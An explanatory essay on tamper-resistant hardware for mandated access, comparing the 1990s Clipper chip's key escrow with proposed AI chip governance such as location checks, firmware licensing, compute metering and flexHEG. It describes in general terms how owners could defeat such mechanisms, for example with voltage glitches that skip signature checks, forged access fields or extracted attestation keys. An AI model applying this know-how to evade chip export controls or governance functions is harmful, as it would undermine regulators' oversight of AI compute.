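# Tamper-Resistant Hardware as the Basis for Mandated Access and AI Chip Governance

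## What is tamper-resistant hardware, and why do mandates lean on it?

Tamper-resistant hardware is built to be hard to read or change, even for the person holding it. Bank cards, phone SIMs, pay-TV cards, printer cartridges and the start-up chips in laptops all contain it. It usually protects cryptographic keys, the secret numbers a device uses to decrypt data or prove its identity, in places the device's issuer cannot monitor.

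Most computer security protects an owner from outsiders, so the owner has reason to install fixes and report faults. Mandated access is a legal or official requirement that a product let a third party, usually a government, read or control something in it. Under such a requirement, the product has to be protected from its owner. The Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip in 1993 as an encryption chip with a way in for the FBI, which was useful to the FBI only as long as users did not tamper with it. The same is true of proposed governance functions in AI chips, which would report, limit or block a chip's use on behalf of someone other than its owner. The owner is a possible attacker who has the device in hand, can work on it in private for months, and can buy more copies to practise on.

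Printer makers and pay-TV companies have faced this problem for decades. Anderson (2020), in the *Tamper Resistance* chapter of *Security Engineering*, observes that their business models turn the customer into the enemy. The customer has a motive to tamper, may have a legal right to try, and may even feel morally obliged to if the lock shortens the product's working life.

A rule written in ordinary software does not last long under these conditions, because whoever controls the machine can replace the program. A bank prevents this by locking its computers in a guarded room. Anderson and Kuhn (1996) argue in *Tamper Resistance* that the critical question is always whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to the device. Their example is the VISA security module, which banks used to generate and check customers' PINs. A service engineer could disable its alarm on one visit and extract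 its cryptographic keys on the next, but this did not worry the banks because they watched the modules and controlled the visits. When a device has a mandated function, its owner controls the room it is in, so the protection has to be inside the device.

### Resistance, response and evidence

Marketing departments like the word "tamper-proof", but *Tamper Evidence* (Smith, 2011) reports that engineers treat it as an aspiration and speak of more modest techniques. *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (Weingart, 2000), a survey from IBM's research laboratory, describes three of these techniques, and a cash machine can illustrate all of them.

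The thick steel case gives the machine tamper resistance by making it slow and laborious to get in, although Weingart mentions thieves who took the whole machine using towing chains and four-wheel-drive vehicles. Inside the case, a small security module holds the keys that encrypt customers' PINs. Opening the module automatically wipes its memory, which is called tamper response. A seal across the service panel, or paint that bleeds red when scratched, would add tamper evidence, which leaves a mark for an inspector to find but doesn't keep anyone out.

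Tamper evidence is useless unless someone checks for it, as Weingart stresses, and under a mandate someone other than the owner has to check. Kömmerling and Kuhn (1999), in *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors*, explain why tamper evidence alone is often enough for banks. A bank customer gains nothing by breaking into their own card, and a customer who notices that someone else has done so can have the keys cancelled. Copyright enforcement needs tamper resistance, because the whole system fails once secrets are extracted from a few cards. A mandated function is closer to the copyright case, since the person best placed to notice the tampering is often the one who did it.

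Tamper response needs power, so a chip without a battery can react only once somebody switches it on. Cutting the power to a memory may also fail to clear it in time. Anderson reports that below about −20 °C some memory holds its contents for several seconds after the power goes, and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Designers can add a cold sensor, but aircraft holds get as cold as −40 °C, and a device that destroys itself when frozen will not survive ordinary shipping. Anderson's group bought security modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived. A false alarm like this costs more when the device is expensive.

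### From a fused key to a signed report

A device needs a root of trust to show a remote party that it is still obeying a rule. The root of trust is the small set of keys and initial code that every later check depends on. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, for example, is an open design for one inside data-centre chips, including GPUs.

A tamper-resistant chip's identity comes from a random number, called the unique device secret, which the factory scrambles and burns into one-time fuses on the silicon. At each cold start the hardware unscrambles the secret, derives the chip's identity key from it and clears the working copy. The manufacturer issues a certificate for that identity. An attacker who obtains the secret can derive the same key and impersonate the chip from another machine. To guard against theft of the secret before delivery, CHIPS Alliance lets the buyer burn in extra random numbers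 on arrival, from which the chip derives a fresh identity. This helps an honest owner against a thief in the supply chain but does little for a government that suspects the owner.

Other fuses hold a fingerprint (a hash) of the public key the chip uses to check the manufacturer's signatures. The hash is not secret, but an attacker who can make the chip use a different one can decide whose software it accepts.

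The boot ROM comes next. It is the first code the chip runs, and it is fixed at manufacture. People trust it because nobody can rewrite it, but that also means nobody can repair it in chips already sold. An attacker who takes control at this stage controls everything the chip runs afterward.

The boot ROM then loads firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. Unlike the ROM, firmware can change, so the manufacturer signs each release with a private key and the ROM verifies the signature before running it. An attacker who stole that key could sign firmware that every chip relying on it would accept. Making one chip skip the check would let the attacker's firmware run only on that chip. An easier attack is to load an old release that has a genuine signature and a known flaw. Caliptra counters this with a minimum version number stored in fuses.

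Caliptra firmware carries both the manufacturer's and the owner's signatures, so no update can be installed without the owner's consent. This is sensible when the chip serves its owner, but under a mandate it would let the owner block any update that tightened the rule. Updates could be blocked even if the owner's consent weren't required, because CHIPS Alliance concedes that "a physical adversary can trivially nullify any recovery or update capabilities", wherever the designer puts them.

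Secure boot repeats the signature check at every stage. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* explains that an iPhone's boot ROM contains Apple's public key and uses it to verify the bootloader, which then verifies the core of the operating system. If a check fails, the phone stops booting and the user has to restore it over a cable. An attacker who defeats one check controls the stage it protects and every later stage, but not the earlier ones.

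Secure boot works locally, and a regulator on another continent learns nothing from it. The last step, attestation, produces a signed statement about the device's identity and the software it is running. In Caliptra each stage measures the next one, that is, computes a hash of it, before handing over control. It then mixes the result into a chain of secrets:

S₁ = mix(S₀, hash of the first firmware, security state)

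S₂ = mix(S₁, hash of the main firmware)

The chip derives S₀ from its fused secret. The security state records, among other things, whether someone has opened the chip for debugging. Each secret yields a key pair. Each stage signs a certificate for the next stage's key, listing the firmware hashes, and does not share its own secret. If an owner alters one bit of the main firmware, S₂ and the signing key both change, and the new certificate shows the altered hash. A remote verifier follows the certificates back to the manufacturer and compares the hashes with a list of approved releases.

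An attacker who extracts a chip's attestation key can sign a report that passes verification while the chip runs something else. An attacker without the key can instead exploit a bug in approved firmware after it starts. The measurement records the firmware as it was at startup, so the report will still show approved firmware.

### Four kinds of attack

Kömmerling and Kuhn sort attacks on tamper-resistant devices into four groups that are still useful. A software attack goes through the device's normal interface and exploits a flaw in its programs, protocols or cryptography. A side-channel attack infers secrets from signals the device gives off in normal operation, such as its power use, timing or electromagnetic radiation. Fault injection disturbs the chip, for example with a brief voltage drop, to cause an error that helps the attacker, such as skipping a signature check. An invasive attack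 opens the package and images, probes or edits the circuits.

These attacks differ a good deal in cost. In 1999 Kömmerling and Kuhn estimated that a complete station for probing chips cost tens of thousands of dollars, or under ten thousand for a buyer willing to wait for second-hand parts. An invasive attack took hours or weeks in a laboratory and destroyed the packaging, but it required little prior knowledge of the chip. The other kinds usually required detailed knowledge, but once prepared they could be repeated on another card of the same type within seconds, often with equipment that looked like an ordinary card reader. Pay-TV pirates therefore tended to start with an invasive attack to learn how a card worked, then use that knowledge to develop a faster and cheaper attack.

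It therefore matters which attacks a design is meant to stop. CHIPS Alliance counts fault injection and side channels as threats, but leaves attacks that remove the package lid outside Caliptra's scope. It warns that an expert could compromise the device secret by reading the fuses, and recommends shielding them, but leaves the physical design to each chipmaker. That scope is reasonable for a cloud company that guards its own data centers, but an owner who wants to disable a governance function can remove the lid.

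### Three classes of attacker

IBM engineers proposed the usual scale of attackers in 1991, in an article on the company's Transaction Security System, a line of products for protecting keys. Anderson and Kuhn took it over:

- Class I, clever outsiders: intelligent people with limited knowledge of the system and moderately sophisticated equipment, who tend to use an existing weakness rather than create one.
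- Class II, knowledgeable insiders: people with specialist training and experience, good instruments and potential access to most of the system.
- Class III, funded organisations: teams of specialists with ample money and the most advanced tools, who may recruit Class II attackers.

The scale let a manufacturer state which attackers a product was meant to stop. IBM designed one early security module to stop knowledgeable insiders and its successor, the 4758, to stop funded organisations. Anderson and his students worked on the 4758 from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way to break its hardware protection, but they did find sequences of legitimate commands that made it leak PINs and keys.

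Other products were broken by attackers of a much lower class than the products' reputations implied. A European signals security agency had described one family of Dallas Semiconductor chips as the most secure processors on general sale. Kuhn broke one of these chips in a student laboratory in under three months, with about $300 of special equipment, which is a Class I attack on IBM's scale. Anderson and Kuhn recount that he fed the chip guessed fragments of encrypted program and watched how it reacted, so neither the protective coating nor the strength of the cipher mattered.

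The attacker classes have also become harder to tell apart since 1991. A focused ion beam workstation, which can cut and rewire the tracks on a chip, cost several million dollars in the mid-1990s. Anderson puts the rental price at about a hundred dollars an hour, and now counts university teams and commercial competitors among the Class III attackers.

The scale has a larger gap for mandates, because it measures skill and equipment in the laboratory. A state attacker has intelligence services and legal power over people and firms as well as its own laboratories, so it may not need to touch the chip at all. Anderson cites Edward Snowden's disclosure that the British agency GCHQ stole the keys to millions of SIM cards by hacking the process that their manufacturer, Gemalto, used to load keys onto them. As early as 1996, a senior official at a government agency who had read a draft of Anderson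 and Kuhn's paper confirmed that no one can keep a chip's contents from a capable, motivated opponent, and that a designer can only make the attack slower and more expensive.

### Keeping a secret and keeping a rule

CHIPS Alliance lists the unique device secret as needing "confidentiality and integrity" protection. For the keys that check firmware, the boot ROM code and the debug settings, it lists only "integrity". An attacker gains nothing by reading these, but can do damage by changing them or by making the chip briefly act as if they had changed.

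A rule can fail even when every secret stays safe. Some early pay-TV cards arrived with all channels switched on, and the broadcaster then sent signals over the air to switch off the ones a subscriber had not paid for. The card needed a higher voltage to record such a signal, and it drew that voltage through a separate contact. Anderson and Kuhn describe how subscribers covered the contact with tape, which stopped the card from storing a cancellation, so they could cancel their subscriptions and keep watching. Nobody had read a key or opened a chip, so an alarm that erased the keys on intrusion would not have gone off.

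A designer can close this gap by making the device useless without a secret that the issuer keeps renewing. Had the broadcaster changed the channel keys every month and sent the new ones only to paying customers, a card that could not store anything new would soon have stopped working. But the rule then works only while the keys stay secret, and in pay-TV they often did not. According to Kömmerling and Kuhn, from about 1994 pirates reverse-engineered almost every type of card processor that European broadcasters used and sold the secrets in cloned cards.

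## What did the Clipper chip need its hardware to protect?

The Clipper chip, like a pay-TV card, depended on secrets stored in hardware that its users possessed. The Clinton administration announced it on April 16, 1993, as a way to give telephone users strong encryption that police with legal authority could still unlock. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-making and code-breaking agency, designed the system. The contractor Mykotronx designed and programmed the chips, and VLSI Technology manufactured them.

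Only one full product ever used Clipper. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that AT&T announced a telephone scrambler in 1992 that used DES, then the public encryption standard. The government worried that criminals would use the scrambler to defeat wiretaps, so it persuaded AT&T to switch to Clipper and agreed to buy a significant number of the new model at over $1,000 each. Blaze was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories and later found Clipper's best-known flaw.

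In February 1994 the US government adopted the Clipper design as a voluntary standard, so nobody had to buy a Clipper phone. But the *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), from the US standards agency NIST, required any conforming device to send the data that would let the government decrypt the call.

### The keys and the access field

Each chip held a cipher called Skipjack, two permanent keys and a serial number. Skipjack encrypts data in 64-bit blocks, using an 80-bit key and 32 rounds of mixing. For each call, the two phones agreed on a new session key and used it with Skipjack to encrypt the conversation.

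The permanent keys were there for the wiretap. Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, explain that every chip had its own 80-bit unit key, while all the chips shared an 80-bit family key. Both authors were close to the project: Denning had reviewed it for the government and Smid managed the key escrow programme. At the start of a call the chip used both keys to build a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field, which it sent to the other phone:

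access field = family key encrypts [session key under unit key (80 bits), serial number (32 bits), checksum (16 bits)]

An investigator tapping the line used the family key to remove the outer layer of encryption and read the serial number. The investigator then sent that number to two escrow agents, NIST and a division of the Treasury, which each held one component of the unit key. Both components were needed to form the unit key, which decrypted the session key, which in turn decrypted the call.

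A user who wanted to avoid this could try omitting the access field or sending a false one. To prevent this, the designers made the receiving chip unable to decrypt anything until it had a valid field. But the receiving chip had no copy of the sender's unit key, so it could not check whether the encrypted session key inside the field was genuine. Blaze concluded that the chip must have relied entirely on the checksum, which the sending chip computed from values that both chips knew, including the session key.

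The government carefully guarded its own copies of the keys. Mykotronx programmed the chips in a secure vault, with an officer from each escrow agent present. If one of the officers stepped out, everyone had to leave and the officers locked the room. Denning and Smid describe the family key's components as stored on floppy disks in a locked box inside a double-locked safe. But every customer received the complete family key inside a chip that cost $26, according to *Clipper Chip Technology*, a description dated April 30, 1993. The chip's resistance to reverse engineering protected that copy of the key.

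### Why the NSA kept Skipjack secret

The NSA classified Skipjack as SECRET. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) records complaints about the secret algorithm from 15 industry organisations and 193 individuals, some of whom pointed out that nobody could evaluate a cipher they could not see. NIST replied that a classified algorithm was "essential to the effectiveness of the key escrow solution", because secrecy stopped anyone from making devices that used Skipjack without the escrow feature.

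Denning and Smid explain that someone who knew only Skipjack could build phones with the government's strong cipher and no escrow, but those phones could talk only to each other. The designers worried less about this, since people who wanted to avoid wiretaps and did not need to talk to a Clipper phone could already use another cipher. They worried more that someone who also knew the family key and the method for building the access field could make a phone that worked with genuine Clipper phones without giving the government access to its calls.

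None of this had much to do with keeping calls private. The government had invited five outside experts to examine Skipjack, and in July 1993 their *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) found no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer than DES's, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key. By the report's calculation, if the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for the cost of breaking Skipjack this way to fall to the 1993 cost of breaking DES.

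They assumed in both judgments that the attacker knew the algorithm, and concluded that the cipher's strength against such attacks "does not depend on the secrecy of the algorithm". But the five reviewers had about five weeks between their first meeting and their report, and they mostly examined the NSA's own evaluation instead of repeating it. Landau, Kent and colleagues (1994), a panel that included two of the five, acknowledged in *Codes, Keys and Conflicts* that the reviewers could not attempt a complete investigation.

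If the reviewers were right, publishing Skipjack would not have harmed callers, but the government would have lost the access mandate, for the reasons that NIST and Denning and Smid gave. The reviewers also said that an outsider might work out from Skipjack design techniques that the NSA used in ciphers for classified data.

The secrecy also explains why Clipper had to be a chip. Several commenters asked for a software version, which would have been cheaper. NIST answered that software is easy to change, so a secure software version of key escrow had been difficult to devise, and it invited the software industry to help.

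### What one opened chip would give away

Suppose a laboratory buys a Clipper phone, opens the chip and reads everything in it, ruining the chip in the process.

The unit key would let the laboratory decrypt calls made with that phone, including any it had recorded earlier. When a commenter raised this risk, NIST acknowledged that the first chip, the MYK-78, had no technical control against it. But the key works only for that phone, which the laboratory already owns. To eavesdrop on somebody else, the laboratory would have to open that person's chip and return the phone in working order.

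The family key would be more useful, because it is the same in every chip. With that key, Skipjack and the structure of the access field, the laboratory could decrypt the outer layer of any access field on any line it could tap. It could then read the serial numbers and work out which phones were calling each other. The conversations would stay private, because each session key would still be encrypted under a unit key the laboratory did not have.

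With the same three secrets, the laboratory could also defeat the mandate by building a device that sent a correct checksum with random bits in place of the encrypted session key. A genuine Clipper phone would accept the field, and the call would proceed normally. The police would discover the problem only when they obtained a unit key and could not decrypt the call with it. If the laboratory published what it knew, other people could build the same device without opening a chip. The government could not have fixed the phones already sold by changing the family key, because NIST's standard allowed each chip to accept that key only once.

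An owner could also cheat by changing a secret without reading it. If the owner altered the unit key inside their own chip, its access fields would still carry valid checksums, but the escrow agents' key would no longer match. The standard therefore called for chips "highly resistant" to any attempt to "obtain or modify" the cipher, the keys or the serial number, whether or not the attempt destroyed the chip. *MYK-78* (1993), a posting to the Cypherpunks mailing list by someone who had talked to Mykotronx's engineers, reports that, as one precaution, the programming equipment wrote the serial number and family key through two pins and then burned those pins out.

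The NSA had a legal plan in case somebody opened a chip. Sommerfeld (1994) reports in *more info from talk at MIT yesterday* that NSA staff told an audience in June 1994 that they had filed a patent application on the Skipjack algorithm and kept it under a secrecy order. If anyone published Skipjack and the family key, they would lift the order, have the patent issued and use it against anyone making a compatible version. The patent might well have deterred a telephone company, but it would have been harder to enforce against a free program that people shared anonymously.

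### How hard was the chip to open?

Official claims about Clipper's resistance to reverse engineering became more specific and more modest over time. *Clipper Chip Technology* calls the chip resistant to reverse engineering by "a very sophisticated, well funded adversary". Nine months later, NIST estimated that the MYK-78 would withstand one to four years of work by specialised laboratories spending $1 million to $4 million. NIST gave this estimate in the notice that approved the standard, while a study of the chip's protection was still under way. The standard set no measure of resistance, which NIST considered difficult to quantify.

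NSA officials were more precise when they visited Bell Labs in early 1994. They did not believe anyone could get a chip's unit key without destroying the chip, according to *Notes on key escrow meeting with NSA* (Blaze, 1994). That would reassure a user who fears that someone will secretly copy the key from their phone. It matters less for the mandate, because a laboratory that wants Skipjack can buy several phones and destroy them. Blaze noted in a clarification two days later, *Followup* (1994), that the officials had made no claim about that kind of attack.

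Clipper's defenders argued, in Blaze's paraphrase, that opening the chip should not matter because it would take the resources of a national laboratory, and anyone with that much money could design an equally strong cipher. This is a fair answer to someone who wants a private cipher, but it doesn't address someone who wants to talk to genuine Clipper phones, or a laboratory that publishes its results so that nobody else has to spend the money.

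Walter Tuchman, one of the five experts in the outside review, investigated the chip's protection against reverse engineering, but his findings do not appear to be public. The interim report covers only the cipher. The group left the rest for a final report on the whole system, but no final report seems to have followed.

The chip had some unusual defences. Its circuit pattern was unclassified, so an ordinary factory could make it. Anderson and Kuhn explain that programmers in the vault then added the classified algorithm and the device's long-term key by fusing tiny links on the finished chip. The links were made of amorphous silicon, which is difficult to see under a microscope, and oscillators scattered over the surface made it harder to pick up useful electromagnetic signals. But after studying published electron microscope images of the links, Anderson and Kuhn judged that someone willing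 to make the effort could recover the secrets by slicing through the chip.

Tim May had come to a similar view from experience. He had started Intel's electron-beam analysis laboratory in 1981 and built equipment there for watching the voltages inside a working processor. In a posting that Williams (1994) recirculated in *clipper cracking*, May wrote that analysing the chip "will not be trivial, but neither will it be impossible." He expected the first step, removing the packaging, to be difficult because manufacturers can mix in hard particles such as sapphire, so that grinding the packaging away also ruins the chip. Photographing the chip layer by layer would show much of how it worked but would not reveal stored data. To read that data, an attacker would have to keep the chip running after opening it, which would take a lot of trial and error. May thought the easiest way to get Skipjack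 was probably to offer someone money for it.

Laboratories of the time could already do the photographic part quickly. Anderson and Kuhn report that a team at Cambridge's Cavendish Laboratory reconstructed the layout of Intel's 80386, the main processor in many personal computers, in two weeks. The team usually needed about six copies of a chip to reconstruct its layout correctly. The 80386 had no fused links to hide its design, so this result is better evidence of the effort needed to read ordinary circuits than of the effort needed to read Clipper's.

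Official bodies' opinions were a poor guide to how much time and equipment an attack would take. Kuhn broke the Dallas Semiconductor DS5002FP in a student laboratory after a European signals agency had praised its chip family. The chip stored its program encrypted in ordinary memory outside the package and decrypted each byte as it was needed. Because it encrypted bytes one at a time, each had only 256 possible values. Kuhn's equipment could try more than 300 guesses a second, so the first and longest search, of 65,536 combinations, could be completed in less than four minutes. Later searches were much shorter. Eventually he could make the chip send out its entire memory. He used the method to extract the secrets of some pay-TV systems and to beat a code lock that Germany's information security agency had set as a challenge.

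Clipper kept its cipher on the chip, so Kuhn's method would not have worked on it. But the agency that praised the Dallas chips had missed an attack that needed no expensive laboratory, and the public had to rely almost entirely on official assurances for Clipper too.

### How the secrets came out

Blaze found the flaw that embarrassed Clipper in 1994 without opening a chip or using any of its secrets. The NSA had given him sample encryption cards containing Capstone, a more advanced chip with the same escrow feature. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994), he showed that a user could send the chip made-up access fields through its normal interface until one passed the 16-bit checksum. This took about 65,000 tries, or 42 minutes by Denning and Smid's estimate, and produced a field that another chip would accept but the government could not use. The delay made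 the trick impractical for phone calls, though not for email. NIST replied in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the designers had known and accepted that a determined user could defeat the access feature. The April 1993 description had allowed 23 bits for authentication, and a checksum of that length would have extended the search to nearly four days.

Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened Clipper's end but that the project would probably have failed anyway, because it required special hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free. The government tried other forms of key escrow for several years and gave up by the end of the decade.

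The government released Skipjack in June 1998. The algorithm was also part of Fortezza, a card the Defense Department used to secure its messages. Blaze had tested the same type of card under an earlier name. In its announcement, the Department of Defense (1998) explained that declassification would let companies develop software and smart cards that worked with Fortezza. Schneier (1998) likewise writes in *The 1998 Crypto Year-in-Review* that the NSA wanted Fortezza in software and had no other way to get it. Crypto-Gram's *Declassifying Skipjack* points out that as long as the algorithms were classified, every card needed physical protection good enough for classified material.

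Cryptographers outside the government could now test the reviewers' conclusion that Skipjack would be safe even if its design were public. Within a day, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues had found a faster attack than trying every key on a version with 16 of the 32 rounds (*Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, 1998). They suggested that Skipjack might not have a large margin of safety, though their attack did not break the full cipher.

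In April 2009 the hardware researcher Travis Goodspeed published a high-resolution image of the MYK-78's surface. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* reproduces it as evidence of how easy the package is to open. But a photograph of the surface does not show which links the programmers fused, and by then nobody needed the chip to learn Skipjack.

No published work appears to show anyone extracting Skipjack or the family key from a Clipper chip. However, Anderson and Kuhn wrote in 1996 that they were "reliably informed" that at least one US chipmaker had reverse engineered Clipper shortly after its launch. They name neither the company nor their source, and do not say what the company recovered. If the report is true, NIST's estimate of one to four years was too long, and the company kept quiet about what it found. Even if the report is false, Skipjack's five years of secrecy are weak evidence that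 the chip was strong, because few people bought Clipper phones and anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap could use another cipher.

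## What would AI chip governance need its hardware to do?

Most proposals for governing AI chips start from security features that Nvidia already builds into its data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, whereas Clipper needed a new chip and a vault to program it in. Nvidia designed these features for cloud computing, where customers who rent machines want assurance that neither the cloud company nor other customers can read or alter their work.

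### What Nvidia's chips already contain

Most of the proposals discuss the H100, an Nvidia GPU from 2022. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites the research organisation RAND as saying that Nvidia fuses keys into the GPU at manufacture, and that the GPU uses secure boot to check its signed firmware and can produce attestation reports. On one version of the card, a security device called the CEC checks the firmware before the GPU may start. It also rejects outdated firmware and can revoke signing keys, according to an Nvidia product brief that Petrie (2024) quotes in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. Petrie infers that the card must have some memory that an owner cannot easily rewrite, because it has to store the minimum firmware version number.

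The GPU also contains small processors that manage the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites a report that each Nvidia GPU has 10 to 40 of these cores, some with full access to the rest of the chip, including its memory controllers. A governance function running on such a core could observe everything the GPU did. Its signals would stay on the same piece of silicon, where an owner could not easily reach them. But the GPU accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so a government could not install the function without Nvidia's help.

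Nvidia's confidential computing feature turns the GPU into a secure enclave meant to protect code and data even from the machine's owner. The customer checks an attestation report before sending the GPU any data. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described the feature as early-access and limited to a single server. A large training run can use thousands of GPUs across many servers. Nvidia has since announced that its Rubin generation extends confidential computing to a whole rack, including the links between processors.

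A mandate would need more than an enclave that protects a customer from the machine's owner. Petrie and Aarne point out that such an enclave can only provide evidence of how somebody used a chip. The owner can still run other software outside the enclave. Nvidia also did not claim that the feature would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. RAND researchers quoted by Ansari found that the H100's protections "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

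### Checking where a chip is

The simplest governance function would report whether a chip is still in the country where its buyer said it would be. A landmark server, which the regulator runs at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its attestation key and returns it, and the server measures the round-trip time, t. No signal can travel faster than light, c, so:

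distance to the chip ≤ c × t ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip's reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Slow routers and processors can only make the chip look farther away, so an owner cannot use delay to make a distant chip look close.

It is safer for the regulator to assume that signals travel at the full speed of light, and to build more landmarks. Assuming that the signal went through optical fibre, where light travels at about two-thirds of that speed, would tighten the limit for the same 10-millisecond reply to 1,000 km. But an owner with a microwave link, which carries signals at nearly the full speed of light, could keep the chip almost 1,500 km away and still pass. If the nearest forbidden country is 600 km from a landmark, a reply within 4 milliseconds rules that country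 out. A compliant chip 100 km away would use 1 millisecond for the round trip through fibre, which leaves 3 for routing and computing the signature.

Ansari cites an estimate by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that several dozen landmark servers would be enough, and that setting up and maintaining the system would cost under $1 million over several years.

The attestation key has to stay secret because the location check only shows where the key is. An owner who extracted the key could load it into an ordinary computer beside the landmark and ship the GPU anywhere. The firmware that handles the key has to stay unaltered so that the owner cannot make it reveal the key. The key also has to be on the same silicon as the GPU's computing circuits, because if it were in a separate component, the owner could leave that component near the landmark and move the GPU.

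A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, in which case the regulator learns only that the chip has stopped responding. That may be enough to start an investigation. To keep the smuggler from using the chip, the firmware would have to disable it whenever it could not confirm the chip's location, which Brass and Aarne call region locking.

### Licensing a chip through its firmware

Offline licensing would disable a chip unless its owner regularly supplied it with permission from a regulator. Petrie designed a version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. Each licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, that contains a chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under seven days on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

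After secure boot, the firmware looks for a licence. It checks that the regulator signed the licence, that the licence is for this chip, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the number permanently and adds the licence's allowance to a meter. The meter counts down as the chip runs, and when it reaches zero the chip stops until it finds another licence. The chip never needs a network connection, because the owner can request licences by email and load them by hand.

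The chip needs almost no secrets to do this. Its firmware contains the regulator's public key, which anyone may read. The regulator's private key must stay secret, but it never enters the chip, and neither does the chipmaker's private key for signing firmware. Someone who stole the regulator's private key could write licences for any chip, so Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators. The chip needs a secret key of its own only if the regulator also wants attestation, for example to check that an owner has been using licences instead of stockpiling them.

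The hardware must prevent tampering with the firmware, the minimum version number, the chip's identity number, the record of used licences, the meter, and the mechanism that stops the chip when the meter runs out. An owner who can restore an old copy of the licence record can reuse a licence, even if the chip signs the record. An owner who can get the chip to accept unsigned firmware can bypass all the other protections. Petrie and Aarne describe a voltage glitch during the signature check as the most common way to do this. Designers can make the attack harder by having the chip repeat the check.

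Petrie would prefer to record used licences in one-time fuses, which nobody can reset, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them to spare. A chip with 100 spare fuses that used one for each weekly licence would run out in less than two years. For the fuses to last five years, each licence would have to cover about two and a half weeks, and a smuggled chip would keep working for longer. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to generate a random request each time it starts and for the regulator to sign it. This prevents licences from being reused and needs no permanent record, but the owner has to contact the regulator at every start.

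Chips already sold pose another problem, because their old firmware has a genuine signature and no licence check. A chip will reject the old version only after its owner has installed the update and raised the minimum version number. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of buying more chips. This might persuade a large cloud company, but not a smuggler, who has no warranty.

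### Counting computation

A licence measured in clock cycles limits how long a chip runs, whatever it is doing. Compute metering would instead count the floating-point operations the chip performs. The European Union's AI Act uses the same unit, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic with other chips. Ansari considers reusing them the cheapest way to meter the chip, but also the weakest against a hostile owner, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and made them accessible through firmware. Other designs would spread the meter over thousands of embedded security blocks or put it in a separate processor.

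The key that signs the count has to stay secret, or the owner could sign any number. The counter and the wires that feed it also have to stay unaltered. If an owner interferes with a wire, the chip will correctly sign a false count, and no cryptography will reveal the error. Petrie suggests taking several measurements and cancelling the chip's remaining allowance if they disagree.

To enforce a limit on a training run, the regulator also has to add up counts from many chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 chips would take 29 days to reach the European threshold. No single chip's total would look unusual, so the regulator would need to know which chips had worked on the same model. The number of chips also makes cheating harder, because an owner who wanted to report half a run's true size would have to disable half the meters. Disabling them would be very expensive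 if each chip needed laboratory work, but a firmware flaw could make it cheap.

### The guarantee processor

In the flexHEG design (short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"), a separate "guarantee processor" enforces a rule. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting this processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and its memory. It would sit between the chip and the outside world, where it could inspect, encrypt and sign the data passing through. An owner could then prove, for example, that a training run had stayed under a size limit, without revealing the run's exact size or any details of the model.

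The design is for agreements between states that do not trust each other, so it has to be public. Each state would want to confirm that no other state had hidden a back door in it. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly selected chips. The NSA could not have offered such inspection for Clipper without revealing the cipher.

The guarantee processor's signing and encryption keys and the owner's data still have to stay secret. The rules, the processor's clock and the list of parties who may approve updates have to stay unaltered. The physical path of the data also has to stay unaltered, because a connection that bypassed the processor would let the AI chip work unobserved even if every key stayed secret.

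How much protection the processor needs depends on whether it supports claims about past use or promises about future use. Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough for claims about past use, as long as tampering with many devices would be detected. A promise about future use must also hold against an owner willing to break it openly, so the enclosure needs a tamper response that permanently disables the AI chip before the owner can break the promise.

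FlexHEG could also remove the veto over updates that Caliptra gives a chip's owner. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could require an update every three months, for example, and block the AI chip if none arrived. This would prevent an owner from continuing to use the chip under an old rule. The power to approve updates could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states, but whoever held it could shut down the chips by withholding updates.

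### How close are these mechanisms to working?

Ansari rated 20 governance mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Ansari considers inspections of data centres and ordinary export controls, among others, deployable now, and rated software-based location checks and licensing that builds on existing attestation features as near-term. The mechanisms rated as requiring research and development include location checks with strong tamper resistance in the hardware, licensing that could resist a state with physical access, compute metering, and flexHEG.

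These ratings come from a review of publications from 2022 to 2026, not from hardware tests. Ansari looked for the most advanced public version of each mechanism and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The near-term rating for location checks therefore depends heavily on Brass and Aarne's analysis. The rating for enclaves relies partly on the flexHEG team's statement in April 2025 that confidential computing did not yet support several GPUs working together. Nvidia's Rubin announcement has since made that statement out of date. The scale also measures how close a mechanism is to a working product, which is a poor guide to how long it would withstand attacks by a hostile owner.

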